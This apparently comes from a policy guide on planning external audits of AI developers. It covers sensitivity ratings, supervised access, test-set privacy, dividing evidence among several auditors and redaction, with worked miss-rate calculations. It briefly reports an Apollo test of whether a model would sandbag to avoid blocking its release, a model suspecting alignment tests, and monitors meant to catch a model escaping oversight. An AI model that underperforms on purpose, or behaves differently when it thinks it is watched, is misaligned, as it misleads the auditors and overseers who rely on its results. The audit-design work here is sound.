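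Records of a model's reasoning can matter even when its answers look fine. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. An auditor who saw only the answers would have missed those signs and been too confident in the result.

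If the list shows that the developer has no evidence about one way a claim could be false, the developer should run a test or weaken the claim. If the list looks like an inventory of each department's folders, whoever wrote it probably started from the documents instead of the claims.

#### 3. Rate the sensitivity of each item

The rating should reflect the harm a leak would cause, and the developer should use it to decide how an auditor sees an item before deciding whether to withhold it. Often a less sensitive substitute is enough. For example, auditors need to know whether they tested the version customers use, but an exact description of that version might reveal how the model works. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier so that auditors can match versions without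 learning anything else about them.

The developer could choose a government body as the auditor for the most sensitive items. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive and the possible harm to outsiders was high. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, whereas private auditors do most of this work for the security of radio devices. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model. However, their study doesn't measure whether public auditors find more faults.

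A rating system has failed if nearly everything ends up in the top category, or if an embarrassing incident report gets a higher rating than a flattering one with the same technical detail.

### Access without copies

An auditor can examine most sensitive material without taking a copy away.

| Means | What the auditor can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Read files on the developer's premises | Slow, and the developer may see what interests the auditor |
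| Monitored laptop or remote system | Search files and run tests from elsewhere | Someone can still photograph or memorise the screen |
| Secure enclave (an isolated part of a chip) | Run private tests on a private model | Needs special hardware and software |
| Cryptographic check | Confirm that a file or an answer matches an earlier record | Doesn't show that the record was honest or complete |

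Restricting notes in a supervised room can make an audit much worse. An auditor who reads a test record on Monday and a change record on Thursday, and can't write anything down, may never notice that they refer to different versions. So the room should hold all the evidence on a claim, and auditors should at least be able to take notes and keep them there.

Auditors will probably need AI tools in the room too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor might prefer another company's model, but that would leak OpenAI's records to a competitor. A model with published weights could run inside the room and avoid both problems, though it might be less capable.

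An access plan can manage people as well as files, and company mergers offer a precedent. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", who see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could similarly keep staff who have seen one developer's training methods from working on audits of that developer's competitors.

Secure enclaves are less mature. They are supposed to let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report a trial by Anthropic and UK AISI, using software from OpenMined and Nvidia chips, but as of January 2026 it had covered only small systems that weren't in real use.

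The simplest cryptographic check is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one number in a model's weights changes the fingerprint. A developer could give its auditors the fingerprint of the tested model, and an auditor could later compare it with the fingerprint of the version customers use. Two auditors could also compare fingerprints of their documents to make sure they had received the same text, without showing each other the documents. More advanced methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights, but they take a lot of computing for a large model.

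None of these methods can reveal a document that the developer left out. A fingerprint of an edited incident report is perfectly valid.

### Why auditors keep their tests private

Auditors have secrets too, because showing test questions to a developer can ruin a test just as publishing them can. Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. Let *P_M* and *P_E* be what the model's owner and the evaluator want to keep private, and *R_M* and *R_E* what each needs from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem when

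*P_M* ∩ *R_E* ≠ ∅ and *P_E* ∩ *R_M* ≠ ∅

The developer and the auditor each need information that the other wants to hide. The developer has a legitimate reason to see the tests, because a question may have the wrong answer key or depend on a missing file, which makes the model look worse than it is. But if an auditor shows the developer a question to prove that it is fair, the auditor can't safely use that question again.

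Testing a model usually means sending questions to the developer's servers, which exposes every question to the developer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully private one. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest adding marked data to a test so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on it.

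Having several auditors helps with both problems. A second auditor can check disputed questions, so the developer doesn't have to see them. And if two auditors test the same claim with different private questions, they can detect leaks by comparing scores. Suppose an older model scores 50% on both sets, while a new one scores 90% on the first and 60% on the second. The first set may have leaked, which neither auditor could have detected alone. So auditors testing the same claim should share the developer's evidence but not their test questions.

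### Who sees what

#### 4. Decide what every auditor receives

Each auditor should get the list of claims, the list of models in use, the version identifiers, a description of the test methods and the allocation table. Most of this information isn't very sensitive, and it lets an auditor recognise when a record held by someone else is relevant to its own claim and ask for that record.

The plan should also state how much computing power each auditor gets. If one auditor gets ten times as much as another, they may disagree about what a model can do merely because one could test it more extensively.

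The common material is too thin if an auditor first learns that an important document exists by reading another auditor's published report.

#### 5. Decide who sees all the evidence on each claim

For each claim, at least one auditor, chosen for relevant expertise, should receive all the information that bears on it and sign the conclusion. Someone should also check for faults that span several claims.

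If an auditor's report shows that they relied on the developer's word for something another auditor had the records to check, the developer divided the evidence wrongly between them.

#### 6. Assign a second auditor to the gravest claims

With a miss rate of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, a second auditor catches another 12% of all faults, so its expected benefit is

chance of a fault × harm if everyone misses it × 0.12

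Suppose a claim about pathogens has a 2% chance of a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm, and a claim about release procedures has a 20% chance of a fault that would do 10. The second auditor is worth 2.4 units on the pathogen claim and 0.24 on the release claim, even though the release claim is ten times as likely to have a fault.

The second auditor should use different methods from the first, preferably have different sources of income, and sign its own report. If it repeatedly finds nothing new, it may be too similar to the first, or there may be little left to find. Planting a few faults would help show which explanation is right.

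### A lead auditor who relies on others

Financial auditors have long had to draw one conclusion from the work of several firms. A large company may own subsidiaries in thirty countries, each with a local auditor, and someone has to sign an opinion on the whole group's accounts. The international standard for this is ISA 600, whose current version covers financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2023.

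Under ISA 600, the group auditor decides where audit work is necessary, directs and supervises the local auditors, and reviews what they report. It remains fully responsible for the audit opinion. Its report doesn't mention the local auditors unless the law requires it, so it can't publicly shift the blame to them. If the company's restrictions keep the group auditor from getting enough evidence, it has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

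The standard also deals with errors that are small in each subsidiary but large in total. The group auditor gives each local auditor a lower threshold for errors than it uses for the group as a whole.

AI audits need something similar. Suppose a model normally gets 1% of easy questions wrong, but gets 3 out of 100 wrong in each of four subjects. In any one subject, at least 3 errors would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so a specialist might reasonably ignore them. Across all four, at least 12 errors in 400 questions would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The specialists should therefore tell the lead auditor about oddities they wouldn't include in their own reports.

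The comparison with financial auditing has limits. Accountants can add up errors in dollars, but there is no common unit for a weak filter and a missing signature. A group auditor can usually review a local auditor's work because both are accountants, but an expert on company governance may be unable to judge a biologist's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also mention the risk that a lead auditor becomes a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work. They want lead auditors to sign their findings, and cite evidence that signing improved results in financial auditing.

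A developer that adopts this model has to let specialists pass evidence to the lead auditor. If the contracts forbid that, the lead auditor is responsible for conclusions it can't check.

### Rules for the course of the audit

#### 7. Fix when auditors may compare findings

Auditors should compare findings after each has submitted a first report, but early enough to re-examine disagreements before anyone publishes. They shouldn't have to wait to share a discovery that calls for immediate action, such as the theft of a model.

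The contracts must explicitly allow auditors to share information with each other, because confidentiality clauses may otherwise prevent it. An early version of California's AB 1405, as summarised by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, would have barred auditors from disclosing a developer's confidential information without written authorisation, except in listed cases such as a subpoena. If auditors can meet in the supervised room where the evidence is kept, they can discuss it without taking any of it out of the building.

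If the auditors first learn that they disagree from each other's published reports, they exchanged findings too late. They are probably waiting for each other if their first reports are only a page long.

#### 8. Set redaction and publication rules

The developer and the auditors should agree in advance on narrow categories of redaction, which should be the same for every auditor. The developer should have a fixed period to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the developer's responses so that readers can see what the developer objected to.

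When there are several reports, a reader may be able to reconstruct a secret by combining two that are each harmless alone, so someone has to check the redactions in all the reports together. The developer shouldn't do this alone, because it could cite the same risk to remove a contradiction between two auditors. An auditor who has seen all the redacted passages could do the check.

If most of the redactions fall in unfavourable passages, either the redaction categories are too broad or someone is misusing them. Readers can't tell whether this is happening, so each auditor should be free to state whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

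#### 9. Record what each auditor saw and was refused

For each item, the record should give the version, the date, and whether the auditor saw a summary, a redacted copy or the full text. It should also list every request the developer refused, with the reason. Each auditor should keep its own copy, because a developer that controlled the only record could alter it later.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they want someone to arbitrate disputes. Both require a record of what the auditor requested and the reason the developer gave for refusing.

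A record with no refusals may only mean that auditors ask informally first and don't file requests they expect the developer to refuse. The record should include these informal requests too.

#### 10. Set the events that widen access

Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to define the conditions for expanding, restricting or revoking access. Suitable events for expanding it include:

- a serious incident
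- a new model that is much more capable than the last
- a disagreement between auditors that they can't resolve with the evidence they have
- a credible warning from an employee

For each event, the plan should name the auditor who gets more access, the material and a deadline in days. For example, after a break-in by an AI agent, the auditor responsible for monitoring might receive the agent's full logs within three days. Giving every auditor more access would expose the most sensitive records to the most people when the developer is under the most pressure, although it would be simpler.

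The Illinois act protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside auditors among the recipients. The plan should therefore state what staff may tell auditors and include the developer's promise not to punish them for it.

Developers can also widen access gradually as an auditor earns their trust, and Stein and colleagues recommend sharing access in stages. This is reasonable for a new auditor, but it rewards auditors for being agreeable, as with SecureBio, so it shouldn't be the only way to get more access. If the developer alone decides whether an event has happened, it will be tempted to judge that incidents aren't serious enough to count.

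### An example with four claims and three auditors

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, that its monitors would detect a model trying to escape oversight, that outsiders can't steal the model's weights, and that the company followed its own release procedure. The first two claims are the most serious. Auditor A leads the audit, B is a generalist, and C specialises in computer security.

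| Auditor | Lead plan | Nearly even plan |
|---|---|---|
| A | All four claims | Pathogens, theft |
| B | Pathogens, oversight | Pathogens, oversight, release |
| C | Theft | Oversight, theft |

Under both plans, the developer makes seven disclosures, each giving one auditor the evidence on one claim, so neither plan can do better just by disclosing more. Two auditors examine each of the first three claims, and one examines the release procedure. Seven disclosures can't be divided equally among three auditors, so the most even split is three, two and two.

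Each auditor misses 40% of faults, and the misses of any two auditors have a correlation of 0.5. Under either plan, two auditors check each of the first three claims and together miss 28% of faults, while one auditor checks the last claim and misses 40%. The average miss rate is therefore 31%. The minimal split, with only one auditor per claim, would miss 40% of faults in every claim.

The plans differ for faults that span two claims. Suppose such a fault is equally likely to involve any of the six pairs of claims, and only an auditor with the evidence on both claims can see it. In the lead plan, auditor A has the evidence for every pair, but in the nearly even plan no auditor has both the theft and release evidence. Auditors miss 38% of these faults under the lead plan and 50% under the nearly even plan.

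This advantage depends on A. A might be weak because it lacks expertise, or simply because it has too much to read. It might also be captured, meaning that it hides what it finds in order to keep its access or income. When two auditors have different miss rates *q₁* and *q₂*, the chance that both miss a fault is

*q₁q₂* + *ρ*√[*q₁*(1 − *q₁*)*q₂*(1 − *q₂*)]

If A misses 60% of faults, A and another auditor together miss 36%. If A is captured, only the other auditor counts.

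| | Faults within one claim missed: lead plan | Faults within one claim missed: nearly even plan | Faults across two claims missed: lead plan | Faults across two claims missed: nearly even plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is as good as the others | 31% | 31% | 38% | 50% |
| A misses 60% | 42% | 35% | 56% | 53% |
| A is captured | 55% | 37% | 90% | 60% |

The lead plan is better with a good lead auditor, slightly worse with a weak one and much worse with a captured one. This comparison is a little unfair to the lead plan, because the captured auditor could instead be B, which has the largest share in the nearly even plan. If exactly one of the three auditors is captured, and each is equally likely to be, both plans miss 42% of the faults within one claim, but the lead plan misses 56% of the faults across two claims, compared with 67% for the nearly even plan.

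The nearly even plan is therefore safer only if the lead auditor is more likely to fail than the others. That is plausible, since the lead has the most access to lose, and a developer with something to hide would have to influence only one firm. The risk is lower if someone other than the developer chooses and pays the lead.

A developer can also keep the lead plan and give B the release evidence as an eighth disclosure. This lowers the share of faults missed within one claim from 31% to 28% if the lead auditor is good, and from 55% to 40% if the lead auditor is captured. Release records are probably less sensitive than the details of dangerous biology tests, so the extra disclosure seems worth making.

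Overlap can also expose a bad lead auditor. With the original miss rates and correlation, an honest A would find 80% of the faults that B finds. If B reports three unrelated faults on the shared claims and A reports none of them, the chance that an honest A would miss all three is only 0.8%. This works only if B and C send their first reports to someone besides A, such as a committee of the developer's board or a regulator. Under ISA 600, local auditors' findings go to the group auditor. If B and C reported to A in the same way, a captured A could leave their findings out.
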